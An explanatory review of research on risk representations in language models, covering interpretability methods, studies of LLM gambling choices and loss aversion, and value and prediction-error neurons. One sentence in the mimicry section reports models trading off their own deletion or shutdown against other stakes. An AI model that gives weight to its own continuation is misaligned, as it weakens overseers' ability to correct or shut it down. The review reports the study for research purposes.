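# Risk features and risk circuits in language models: do they shape choices under uncertainty?

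## What a risk feature or risk circuit would be, and how one is tested for

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When the text describes a choice between a safe option and an uncertain one, the continuation is a decision, and researchers have begun to look inside the network for what produces it. A risk feature, loosely defined, is a pattern in the network's internal numbers that represents risk. A risk circuit would be the connected parts of the network that compute how risky an option is and use the result to produce an answer.

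Suppose a prompt offers a model $40 for certain (option A) or a coin toss that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails (option B), and the model answers A. The network may have computed something like the riskiness of the toss, which led it to answer A, or the words "for certain" may have made A the likelier continuation without riskiness playing any part. The answer is the same in both cases, so researchers read the network's internal numbers and then change them to see whether the answer changes too.

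### Gambles and attitudes towards them

A gamble, which economists also call a lottery, is an option whose possible outcomes have stated or learnable probabilities. Its expected value is the sum of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The coin toss has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50, so a chooser who cared only about expected value would take it over the $40. The model that answered A gave up $10 of expected value for safety, so it was risk-averse on this choice. If it had taken the toss over a sure $60, it would have been risk-seeking. A chooser's risk attitude is how far it departs from expected value, and whether it does so toward safety or toward risk.

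Loss aversion can explain the same answer. It is the weight, written λ, that a chooser gives to a loss relative to an equal gain. If the chooser treats the $40 as money already in hand, the toss becomes a gain of $60 or a loss of $40, worth 0.5 × 60 − λ × 0.5 × 40. This is +10 when λ = 1 and −10 when λ = 2, so the chooser takes the toss if λ is below 1.5 and declines if it is above. A single refusal therefore fits a dislike of uncertainty and loss aversion equally well, and estimating either takes many varied choices.

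### Four things "risk" can mean inside a model

The word "risk" has too many meanings to be a search term. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists several technical uses, including an unwanted event, its cause, its probability and its statistical expectation. For a language model facing a choice, four meanings need to be distinguished.

The sense of risk closest to economics is the spread of a gamble's outcomes, usually measured by the variance or its square root, the standard deviation. Expected reward, which is how much an option pays on average, is a separate quantity. For a bet that pays $100 with probability p, the expected reward is 100p dollars, which rises in a straight line with p. The standard deviation is 100 × √(p(1 − p)) dollars, which is zero at both ends and largest at p = 0.5. A 10% chance and a 90% chance have the same standard deviation, $30, but expected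 rewards of $10 and $90. If an experimenter only used bets with p below one half, the two quantities would rise together, and the experimenter could not tell from the activations which one a vector represented. A single unit could also represent both quantities. *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty* describes single dopamine neurons that carry a brief signal for predicted reward and a more sustained one for variance.

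The spread of a gamble's outcomes covers several properties that can affect choices differently. The gambling experiment in *Discriminating Formal Representations of Risk in Anterior Cingulate Cortex* varied each gamble's variance, probability of loss and largest possible loss independently, while holding expected value constant. Gambles with larger variance had a lower certainty equivalent, which is the sure sum a person would accept in place of the gamble. The researchers had not expected the certainty equivalent to rise with the probability of loss, but it did.

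Risk in the everyday sense can also mean the danger of a situation described in text. A passage about a gas leak or a pending lawsuit describes such danger but offers no options, odds or payoffs. A network might represent the danger as a topic, much as it represents that a passage is about cooking.

Finally, there is the model's own readiness to take chances. Unlike spread, expected reward and danger, this is a property of the model rather than of what it is considering. Two models could therefore represent the variance of the coin toss identically and still answer differently.

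### Activations, directions and features

Current language models are mostly transformers, networks that pass every token through a stack of layers. The numbers that the network computes at a given layer and token are its activations. Most of the work on risk concerns the residual stream, the running vector at each token to which every layer adds its output:

h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added)

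Here h_0 encodes the token itself. Each layer adds two contributions, one from attention, which moves information between tokens, and one from an MLP, which transforms the information at each token separately. The vector is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and several thousand in larger ones. The network uses the vector's final state to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The logit of "B" minus the logit of "A" measures how strongly the model favours the gamble, and this difference can change even when the printed answer stays the same.

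A direction is a fixed vector v in this space that researchers take to stand for a concept or a tendency. The product h·v (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up) measures how far an activation extends along it. The simplest recipe subtracts one average from another:

v = (mean activation on risky examples) − (mean activation on safe examples)

The vector v also captures any other difference between the two sets of examples. If the sets are alarming and harmless passages, v will represent danger and probably some alarmed vocabulary. If they are rounds in which the model bet high and rounds in which it bet low, v will represent something about readiness to bet. The subtraction doesn't make these two vectors line up, and two unrelated vectors in a space of several thousand dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The method also assumes that the network stores a concept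 along a straight line. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this assumption among the field's core hypotheses and notes that nobody has rigorously proven it.

A probe, or readout, is a simple model trained to predict a label from activations. For example, a probe might predict the stated chance of winning from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt.

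A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The d's are the dictionary directions, b is a constant vector, and each f measures how active its direction is. Training penalises reconstruction error and the total size of the f's, so most of them are zero for any given token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to small language models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with dictionaries of up to 34 million directions. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations,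 leaving up to 35% unexplained. After training, people or other language models give a direction a label, such as "risk", by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

A feature is one of these dictionary directions or, more loosely, any direction that stands for a concept. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict a concept and to be causally relevant to it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any subspace of the activations and leaves the subspace's meaning to be established by experiment. This broader usage is safer because it does not assume what the tests below are meant to establish. The survey defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, in which the nodes are components or features and the edges represent the flow of information between them.

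### Decoding

The four standard tests are easier to follow on a toy case in which the residual stream has only two numbers, h = (3, 4). We set v = (1, 0), so the first number is the supposed risk variable, with the value 3.

Decoding means predicting a label, such as a stated probability, from a network's activations. Researchers fit a probe on some prompts and check its predictions on others. Success shows that the activations correlate with the label. This test is easy to pass when the quantity is printed in the prompt, because the network has to take in "50%" to process the text. A probe's accuracy shows that a property can be extracted from the activations, but it is not evidence for or against the model using that property. Yanai Elazar and colleagues made this point in 2021, and *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) restates it.

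An experiment on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, shows how a variable that can be read from a model's activations can seem to affect its choices. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for a representation of the difference between an open "paper" gain or loss and a settled, or realised, one. The distinction affects how much risk people take next. A direction built from 756 matched pairs of prompts separated the two kinds on new prompts, and bets were 84 Swiss francs larger for each standard deviation along it. But once the analysis controlled for the prompt's topic, amounts and similar properties, the difference fell to 5 francs, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The prompts that scored high on the direction also drew large bets for other reasons.

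### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

h becomes h + c·v

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced steering in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. In the toy case with c = 2, steering changes (3, 4) to (5, 4). If the model now takes the coin toss instead of the $40, steering was enough to change its choice. This result doesn't show whether the model makes such a change on its own. Joshi and colleagues say that steering identifies a control handle, but that further evidence is needed to claim the handle is also a variable in the model's own computation.

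A large enough push in any direction can disturb an answer, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of random vectors of the same size. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight random directions in each of their four models. They counted an effect only if it lay more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average random effect, in the intended direction. Reversing the sign of c is another useful check, because a direction that controls risk-taking should have opposite effects at opposite signs. Walsh and Barkett's direction failed this check, since the average bet rose by about 12 francs at a strength of −50 and by about 7 at +50. The median change was zero at every strength they tried.

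The experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues also bears on the four senses of risk, because it separated readiness to take chances into what models report about themselves and how they play. The models answered questionnaires about their own risk-taking and played two games in which each further card or balloon pump adds to the reward but risks losing it. Vectors from descriptions of risk-loving or outgoing people shifted the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but shifted play in none of 40. Vectors from the models' own choices in one of the games shifted play in that game in all 16 combinations of method, model and game, but only about 7% of the effect carried over to the other game, and the effects on the questionnaires were weak and inconsistent. The vectors that shifted play were nearly perpendicular to those that shifted questionnaire answers.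 Attitude to risk was therefore not a single vector in these models, and a study that changes how a model describes its own risk-taking can't assume it has also changed how the model bets.

### Removal

Removal, or ablation, deletes the component of the activation along v. For a v of length 1:

h becomes h − (h·v)v

Setting the first component to zero turns the toy activation (3, 4) into (0, 4). If the model's choices between gambles and sure sums then change, that is evidence that the component was necessary for the original choices. Steering cannot provide this evidence, because it adds something that may not have been in the activation.

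Zero is an arbitrary replacement, though. If the first number is usually around 2, setting it to 0 creates an unusual activation, which may itself cause the damage. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) defines a feature's causal role using mean ablation, a gentler version that replaces the component along v with its average over a large set of prompts. In the toy case, the result would be (2, 4). The matching control deletes the same number of randomly chosen directions.

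A feature can contribute to a model's answer even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied GPT-2 small on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Removing a feature that was selective for a name weakened the model's preference by 0.7 logits, but the model was still right on 98% of prompts after fifteen such features were removed together.

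### Activation patching

Patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with its value from another run, or with an average over a group of runs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure, which applies to gambles as follows.

1. Write two prompts that differ in one respect. Both offer a sure $40; one offers an 80% chance of $100 and the other a 20% chance.
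2. Run the model on the 80% prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the 20% prompt, but overwrite one activation, say the residual stream at layer 15 and the last token, with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the answer moves towards the answer to the 80% prompt.

Suppose the model's lean towards the gamble is +2 logits on the 80% prompt, −1 on the 20% prompt, and +1.4 on the 20% prompt after an activation is copied in from the 80% run. The patch has recovered (1.4 − (−1)) / (2 − (−1)) = 0.8 of the difference, so that activation was sufficient to restore most of the effect of better odds. Copying the activation from the 20% run into the 80% run tests whether the original activation is necessary to maintain the choice.

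Restoring a component and spoiling it can give different results. If the model chooses the gamble only when components X and Y both signal good odds, restoring X alone has no effect, while spoiling X alone stops the model from choosing the gamble. If either signal is enough, restoring X alone brings the choice back, and spoiling X alone has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend choosing between the two tests with this in mind.

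Unlike the other tests, patching can show mediation, meaning that the effect of the stated odds on the answer passes through a particular part of the model. Path patching replaces the signal along a single connection, which helps distinguish components that act on the answer directly from those that act through another component.

Patching tests only for what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines which sense of risk is tested. An 80% chance of $100 and a 20% chance of $100 have the same variance, so patching between them can test for expected reward or the printed number, but not for spread. Testing for spread would require a pair such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 25% chance of $200, which share an expected value of $50 but have standard deviations of $50 and about $87.

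### A ladder of claims

Claims about risk inside a model come in four strengths, and each needs evidence that the weaker ones do not.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Risk is decodable | A probe predicts one stated sense of risk on new prompts, better than with shuffled labels and better than surface cues such as topic or amount would allow |
| A direction can move choices | Steering shifts choices the predicted way, reverses with the sign, and exceeds random directions of the same size |
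| The model ordinarily uses that direction | With no push added, removing the direction or patching it between runs changes choices, more than random removals do and without general damage |
| A traced circuit computes it | Specific components and connections lead from the prompt to the choice; disabling them disrupts it and keeping only them preserves it, compared with random sets of the same size |

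The easiest mistake is to conclude that a model ordinarily uses a direction because changing that direction changes its choices. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) sets a sensible standard. It calls a direction causal for betting only if adding it raises the bet by more than adding a random direction does, and removing it lowers the bet. The paper does not claim to have found a circuit. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on how models work internally and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the method behind them supports.

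Joshi and colleagues also use the word "necessary" more strictly than Heimersheim and Nanda, who call an activation necessary if disrupting it breaks the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues reply that necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a particular input, which an average over many prompts does not establish. The dispute matters less in practice if "necessary" is qualified with "on average, for the prompts tested, with this kind of replacement".

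The survey by Barez and colleagues gives two usable measures for circuits. Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears when researchers disable the circuit, and sufficiency is the share that remains when they disable everything else. Small circuits rarely score well on both, and according to the survey, a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. A risk circuit that explained this much would be a good result, but other pathways in the model would still account for part of the choice.

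None of the four claims establishes that "risk" is the right name for a component. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that a component can matter to a behaviour and be decodable without having the role researchers assign to it, and that matched interventions are needed to test that role specifically. Kocielnik and colleagues found an example. Vectors from direct instructions to take or avoid risk changed both questionnaire answers and choices in games, which seemed to show a general disposition. But when the researchers subtracted the parts of those vectors that carried surface cues, such as a pull towards larger quantities, 32% of the effect on the games remained.

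## How language models choose between gambles

The newest language models mostly choose whichever option has the higher expected value, which leaves little for an internal risk variable to explain. Older and smaller models depart from expected value more often, but the size and even the direction of the departure change with the wording of the question, so a single internal cause is less likely.

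### Estimating loss aversion from choices

A common task offers a model a series of gambles, each with a 50% chance of gaining G dollars and a 50% chance of losing L dollars, and asks it to accept or reject each one. Researchers can then fit a logistic regression to the answers:

P(accept) = σ(β0 + βG·G + βL·L)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. The coefficient βG is what each extra dollar of possible gain adds to the score. The coefficient βL is the effect of each extra dollar of possible loss, and it is normally negative. Loss aversion is the ratio of the two:

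λ = −βL/βG

As an invented example, suppose the fit gives β0 = 0, βG = 0.10 and βL = −0.15. Then λ = 1.5, so a dollar lost counts as much as $1.50 gained. A gamble that gains $100 or loses $60 scores 10 − 9 = 1, and the model accepts it 73% of the time. If the possible loss is $80, the score is 10 − 12 = −2 and the model accepts 12% of the time, even though the gamble is worth $10 on average.

The intercept β0 measures the model's general reluctance to accept gambles, whatever the amounts. With β0 = −2, βG = 0.10 and βL = −0.10, λ is 1, yet the model would accept a gamble that gains $100 or loses $90 only 27% of the time. An analysis that left out β0 could mistake this reluctance for loss aversion. The overall size of the coefficients determines how consistently the model makes the same choice about a given gamble. Multiplying all three by ten leaves λ unchanged but raises the 73% in the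 first example to more than 99.9%. An intervention such as a fear vector could therefore make a model's choices noisier without changing its loss aversion.

Many studies fit a richer formula from prospect theory, the model of human choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It combines loss aversion with diminishing sensitivity to larger amounts and a distorted weighting of probabilities. With more parameters, more combinations of values can explain the same choices. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, show that λ and decisiveness can't be separated in gambles that involve only losses, because the formula multiplies them together. When they fitted one version of the theory to people's choices, the parameter for risk attitude was 0.04, which is extreme risk aversion. A second version, with separate decisiveness for gains and losses,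 gave 0.87 for the same choices, close to the neutral value of 1. A fitted parameter therefore need not correspond to anything inside the chooser.

### Recent models mostly follow expected value

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, gave nine models choices between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, with amounts from £0.20 to £12. Five of the nine, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble on at least 94% of trials when it was worth more on average than the sure amount, and on at most 10% when it was worth less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B followed this pattern less closely. GPT-4o mini took more than half of the gambles that were worth less, and Llama 4 Maverick refused most gambles regardless of their average value. Estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 in studies of people.

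Most of the models were risk-averse, but this mainly affected their choices when the two options had the same expected value. On those trials, they chose the gamble over the sure amount 11–38% of the time.

The models also rated how each outcome would feel. When they saw one outcome at a time, eight of the nine rated gains as more intense than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. These ratings did not reliably predict choices better than the amounts of money did. Kocielnik and colleagues similarly found that what models report about their own risk-taking differs from how they play.

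Loss aversion seems to have declined over successive models. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 30 sessions of a 90-trial gambling task with each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and compared the results with those of 747 people. Loss aversion was highest in GPT-3.5, similar to people's in GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and below the neutral level in GPT-4.1. Choices also became less noisy with each model. The parameter for risk aversion, which describes how each extra unit of money adds less value as amounts grow, did not change significantly. According to the fit, the newer models gambled more because of weaker loss aversion and changes in two other parameters, which pull a chooser towards or away from gambles regardless of their value. A researcher looking for a single risk variable would therefore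 have several candidates even in this one task.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) followed the trend to late 2026. In the basic task, models chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, worth 10 on average, and a sure amount between 5 and 15. Among the full-size OpenAI models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The last figure amounts to risk neutrality with ties going to the safe option, since a model that gambles against a sure 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 scores about 9.5. The researchers also tried 37 rewordings of the problem and 31 irrelevant or uninformative additions, which hardly changed the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6.

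Their explanation is that newer models calculate the expected value and act on it. This would make them risk-neutral, and their choices would be stable because the calculation gives the same answer however the question is put. Evidence from older models fits this explanation, since they were closer to neutral when the prompt made the comparison easier by showing all the sure amounts together or asking for reasoning before the answer.

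However, the older models could usually calculate expected values. In more realistic scenarios, most of the models, old and new, wrote out the expected value in at least 93% of the answers that went against it, and they rarely got it wrong. Older models more often chose against it because of details in the scenario, so a model may compute a quantity without basing its choice on it.

Even the newest models do not always follow expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral towards a gamble worth $10 but gave up about 8% of the value of one worth $10 million in exchange for certainty. It was also strongly risk-averse when choosing a fund for teachers' pensions. Claude Opus 5 was risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios. Its stated reason in the pension case was that a shortfall would harm retirees who could not recover from it, even though the riskier fund had the higher expected return.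 This explanation may not reflect how the model reached its choice. If it does, the cause was a judgement about pensions, not a general aversion to variation in outcomes.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, account for much of the difference. Ge and colleagues compared 20 models with 360 people on three basic pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the options, the framing as gains or losses, the kind of explanation they requested, and whether they presented each gamble as stated odds or as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs.

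Across these conditions, the choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal expected-value maximiser. The choices of conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat correlated at below 0.5, and their answers often changed with the order of the options. Neither group chose much like people, whose choices correlated at only 0.14 with the maximiser's. The researchers attribute that low figure to their selection of gambles, which brought out human departures from expected value. The study also used only three pairs of gambles, which is a narrow basis for a claim about two kinds of model.

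Some open models come in versions with and without training in mathematical reasoning, which allows a closer comparison. The reasoning versions of Qwen and Olmo consistently chose more like an expected-value maximiser. Asking a conversational model for a mathematical explanation did not have the same effect, and its choices were often further from expected value than when it was asked for a single sentence. The small open reasoning models were also less robust than the leading ones. When the prompt listed past payoffs instead of stating the odds, nearly all the open models moved sharply away from expected value, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only a little.

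Models that have no room to calculate on the page look quite different. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, made twelve non-reasoning models choose between two investments with a single token. Each option came with an expected return μ and a standard deviation s, both in per cent. For the open models, the researchers read the logits of "A" and "B" directly and fitted the difference to a simple value function:

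V = μ − β·(s² + μ²)

Like λ, β is estimated as minus the ratio of two coefficients. A positive β means risk aversion, and β was positive for all twelve models, ranging from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. This difference is large enough to change some choices. For example, the fitted formula predicts that Qwen would choose a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30% over a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, while Ministral would choose the safer investment.

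Every model preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and preferences were almost never circular. But the strength of a preference also depended on the answer labels and on which other options were offered. When A and B were the same investment, nine of the twelve models put nearly all their probability on one letter. Adding a third investment that was worse than both others shifted the odds between the original two, in some models by a large factor. Buchanan and Foster corrected for the label bias by swapping the labels and averaging the results. Researchers who skip this step when studying a model's internals could mistake a direction that represents "answer A" for one that represents safety.

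### How much depends on the wording

If λ measured a lasting disposition, it should stay about the same when "70%" is replaced with "likely". *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models and 35 pairs of lotteries, sampling each pair 256 times. The study first fitted prospect theory to choices with numerical odds. The theory described the choices of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B too poorly to be useful. Estimates of λ ranged from 0.01 to 4.00 across the seven models, compared with 2.63 in the human study that supplied the lotteries. An estimate of 0.01 would mean that the model gives losses almost no weight, which more likely reflects a poor fit than a real attitude.

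They then estimated which probability matched each phrase for each model by offering it choices between a gamble described with the phrase and gambles with stated probabilities. If a model was indifferent between a "likely" win and a 75% chance of the same win, they took "likely" to mean 75% for that model. Finally, they replaced the numerical probabilities in the lotteries with phrases that roughly matched them. The estimates of risk attitude stayed fairly steady in most models, but those of loss aversion and probability weighting shifted. The researchers had switched off reasoning or forbidden expected-value calculations, so the result describes quick answers and may not hold for reasoning models used normally.

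The story around a gamble can affect a model's choice more than the phrasing of the odds. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, wrote scenarios with three options of equal expected value and different spreads. In a championship match, five models chose the riskiest play 86% of the time when their team was behind and 1% when the score was level. The effect reversed in a scenario about changing careers, where the models were more cautious when facing a loss. The match is a flawed test because a small, certain improvement would not save a team that is far behind, so the team has good reason to take chances. But the reversal is hard to explain with any fixed attitude to losses.

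Payne's models included the reasoning model o3, which was as sensitive to the match as the others. This is compatible with the stability Ge and colleagues found, because Payne's options all have the same expected value. Calculating it does not settle the choice, so the story can determine which option a model picks. When Payne reduced the problems to bare mathematics, the effect disappeared in both models he tested, o3 and GPT-4o. The language of the prompt can also matter. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini showed different risk attitudes in English and Chinese when simulating survey respondents.

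### Whether the biases are copied from text

This instability may arise because the models have no risk attitude and repeat descriptions of human behaviour in their training text. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) make the best experimental case for this explanation in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, using GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B.

In one experiment, researchers told the models that two invented currencies had equal value and that people preferred 12 units of the first to 11 of the second. That preference shows only that people like more money, but GPT-4o inferred in every session that people favoured the first currency, and both models then favoured it in their own choices. In another experiment, the models read about a fictitious study whose participants were either loss-averse or drawn to gains, and the models' own choices shifted in the same direction as the participants'. The shift was almost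 the same whether the study had 10,583 participants or 43.

Yechiam and Tarabeih put the abstract of one of three meta-analyses of human loss aversion into the prompt before offering a series of coin-toss gambles. The analyses reported average values of λ of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after the first abstract and 1.04 after the third, compared with 1.09 when it read none. Qwen's changed much less, from 1.17 to 1.05. With the full papers in place of the abstracts, GPT-4o's λ still ranged from 1.52 to 1.08. The first paper made GPT-4o more loss averse even though it describes loss aversion as a bias. If one abstract can have this effect, the large literature on loss aversion in a model's training data might too.

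The last experiment may not be evidence against real preferences. Its prompt told the models to answer using "only" the information provided, so a model that adopted the paper's λ may have been following instructions. This objection doesn't apply to the fictitious experiment, whose prompt had no such instruction.

GPT-4o's λ of 1.09 without any abstract is a bigger problem for the mimicry account. If the model had copied its loss aversion from the research literature, where the best-known estimates are near 2, its λ should have been well above 1. Copying also weakened when it lowered the expected value. In a version of the currency experiment where people did have a real preference, that preference swayed 37.5% of sessions when following it left the expected value unchanged and 17% when following it halved the expected value. Something other than imitation, probably expected value, was limiting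 the effect.

The defender can also point to consistency. A loose collection of copied phrases would not produce the near-absence of circular preferences in Buchanan and Foster's study. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested trade-offs involving matters such as a model's own deletion or shutdown, where models have little human behaviour to copy, though plenty of fiction. GPT-4o's choices responded systematically to the stakes in all six categories, but GPT-5's did so in only three, so this coherence does not simply increase with capability.

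The mimicry experiments show that text in the prompt can set λ in two conversational models, but not where λ comes from when the prompt contains no such text. They also do not rule out an internal variable, since a model could copy a group's behaviour by first representing how cautious the group is. Patching activations between a prompt with the first abstract and one with the third could test for such a variable.

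### What an internal study can expect to find

A model that follows expected value has to represent the value of each option and compare the two. To choose between $40 and a coin toss for $100, it needs only 40, 50 and the difference, not the spread of the toss. A probe might still decode the spread, because it follows from the amounts in the prompt, but removing it should not change the choice. It would therefore be unsurprising to find no risk variable that controls choices between ordinary gambles in the newest models. Ties, very large stakes and scenarios such as the pension fund are better places to look for one, because choices there depart from expected value or depend on other things as well.

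Most studies of model internals use small open models, whose choices are less orderly. Llama 3.1 8B is one example. A simple formula with risk aversion accounts for 89% of the variation in its logits in Buchanan and Foster's investment task, but prospect theory could not usefully describe its choices between lotteries. Its preferences are also weak. The fitted values imply that it chooses a 5% return over a riskier 10% return only about 53% of the time. A steering vector with a small effect could reverse such a preference, so a large change in the printed answers would not show that the vector had acted on an important part of the model.

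Another reason results from such models may not carry over to a frontier reasoning model is that a reasoning model can write out a calculation, such as "0.5 × 100 = 50", before it answers. The number that decides the choice is then in the text, where the model can use it to generate later tokens. An experiment that changes activations only at the end of the prompt would act before that calculation, so the model might still work out the right answer.

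## Neurons that track expected reward

Researchers have found signals inside language models that behave like the value estimates needed to choose by expected value. They first found them in Llama 3 70B as it learned simple games from its prompt, and later in smaller models answering mathematics questions. Neither set of experiments could have revealed a representation of risk, because the spread of outcomes was either zero or determined by the expected reward.

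### State value and the temporal-difference error

Both lines of work borrow from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. The temporal-difference error measures how much better or worse things have just become than the agent expected:

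δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

In a game with two moves, the first leads to a room and the second can earn points. The agent values the starting position at 4 points and the blue room at 10, and γ is 0.9. When the agent enters the blue room, it receives no points, but δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = +5 because its prospects have improved. If it then receives 10 points and the game ends, δ = 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 because it expected those points. If it receives nothing, δ = −10.

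The agent learns by moving its estimate a small step in the direction of the error. With a step size of 0.1, the estimated value of the starting position rises from 4 to 4.5. Q-learning, a common version of the method, keeps a separate estimate, called a Q-value, for each action in each state.

### Prediction errors in Llama

The search for these quantities inside language models goes back to *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2025), first released in October 2024. In the paper's main task, Llama picked left or right to reach one of two states, then picked again to earn a fixed number of points. It played 30 rounds. The first seven used random moves, and the prompt contained the full history. Llama 3 70B often found the best route, while the 8B version stayed near chance. Q-learning predicted the larger model's choices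 better than a rule based only on immediate points or one that repeated earlier moves.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each of Llama's 80 layers and compared its features with the errors that a Q-learning agent would have made. The best match, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58. The highest correlation among several thousand features will be partly luck, so removing the feature gives better evidence. Setting it to zero made Llama play worse and less like a Q-learner. As a control, the researchers removed the layer 34 feature that correlated least with the errors, and this did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning. The control is weak, because a feature with almost no correlation may rarely be active, and removing it would then change little regardless of what it represented.

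Multiplying the error feature by −10 also weakened the match between later features and the Q-values, as we would expect if Llama used the error to update its estimates.

In a second task, Llama predicted the next move of Q-learning agents crossing a 5 × 5 grid from their earlier moves. The agents lost a point for each step and gained one for reaching the goal. Removing four error features made the predictions much worse, while removing weakly correlated features had little effect. The values in this task were those of the agent in the text, so the features may represent another agent's expected reward rather than Llama's own.

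A reviewer suggested that Llama might be copying the moves from its best earlier round. Demircan and colleagues tested this on a 7 × 7 grid with random starting points. Copying did no better than chance there, but Llama still learned to predict the moves. They also repeated most of their analyses on Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The correlations were similar, although neither model played the two-move game as well as Llama.

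In a third task, which had no rewards, Llama predicted the next word in a sequence produced by a random walk through a hidden network. Its activations again contained temporal-difference errors, this time about which words were likely to come up. Removing the best-matching feature cut accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, where the highest possible was 25%. A temporal-difference error in a language model is therefore not necessarily about reward.

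### Value neurons

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for the same quantities in models answering test questions. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the discount factor was almost exactly 1, so the value of a half-finished answer is the probability that the model will get the question right. In this paper, a "neuron" is one number in the residual-stream vector.

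The method had three steps.

1. Train a probe on one layer. The probe is a small two-layer network that takes in the activations and outputs an estimate of V. Training minimises the squared temporal-difference errors along the model's own answers, which pulls each estimate towards the next one and the last estimate towards 1 or 0.
2. Test the probe on new questions, using only the activations at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. The score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a question the model will get right above one it will get wrong. Guessing scores 0.5.
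3. Rank the probe's inputs by the total size of their weights, discard the lowest-ranked ones and test again without retraining.

The probe's AUC stayed roughly level even with 99% of its inputs removed. The researchers call the remaining 1% value neurons, which in the 7B Qwen model are about 36 of 3,584 inputs. The pattern held in Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Phi-3.5 mini, and across tests of mathematics and science. A later revision of the paper added tests of coding and instruction-following. A few inputs are therefore enough to make the prediction, but the discarded 99% may contain the same information. Training a new probe on only the discarded inputs would test this.

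Many of the same neurons ranked highest on different datasets. In one layer of the 14B Qwen model, about three quarters of the top 1% of neurons for GSM8K (school mathematics) were also in the top 1% for ARC (science questions), compared with about 1% expected by chance. Qwen 2.5 7B also shared just under half of its value neurons with each of two versions trained with reinforcement learning, so much of the pattern was present before any training on rewards for correct answers.

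The signal at the end of the question is weak, however. With Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on one mathematics dataset had an AUC of 0.692 on another, compared with 0.661 for ranking the questions by length and 0.640 for asking the model for its confidence. Much of the probe's signal at this stage may reflect how hard the question looks. By the end of the answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

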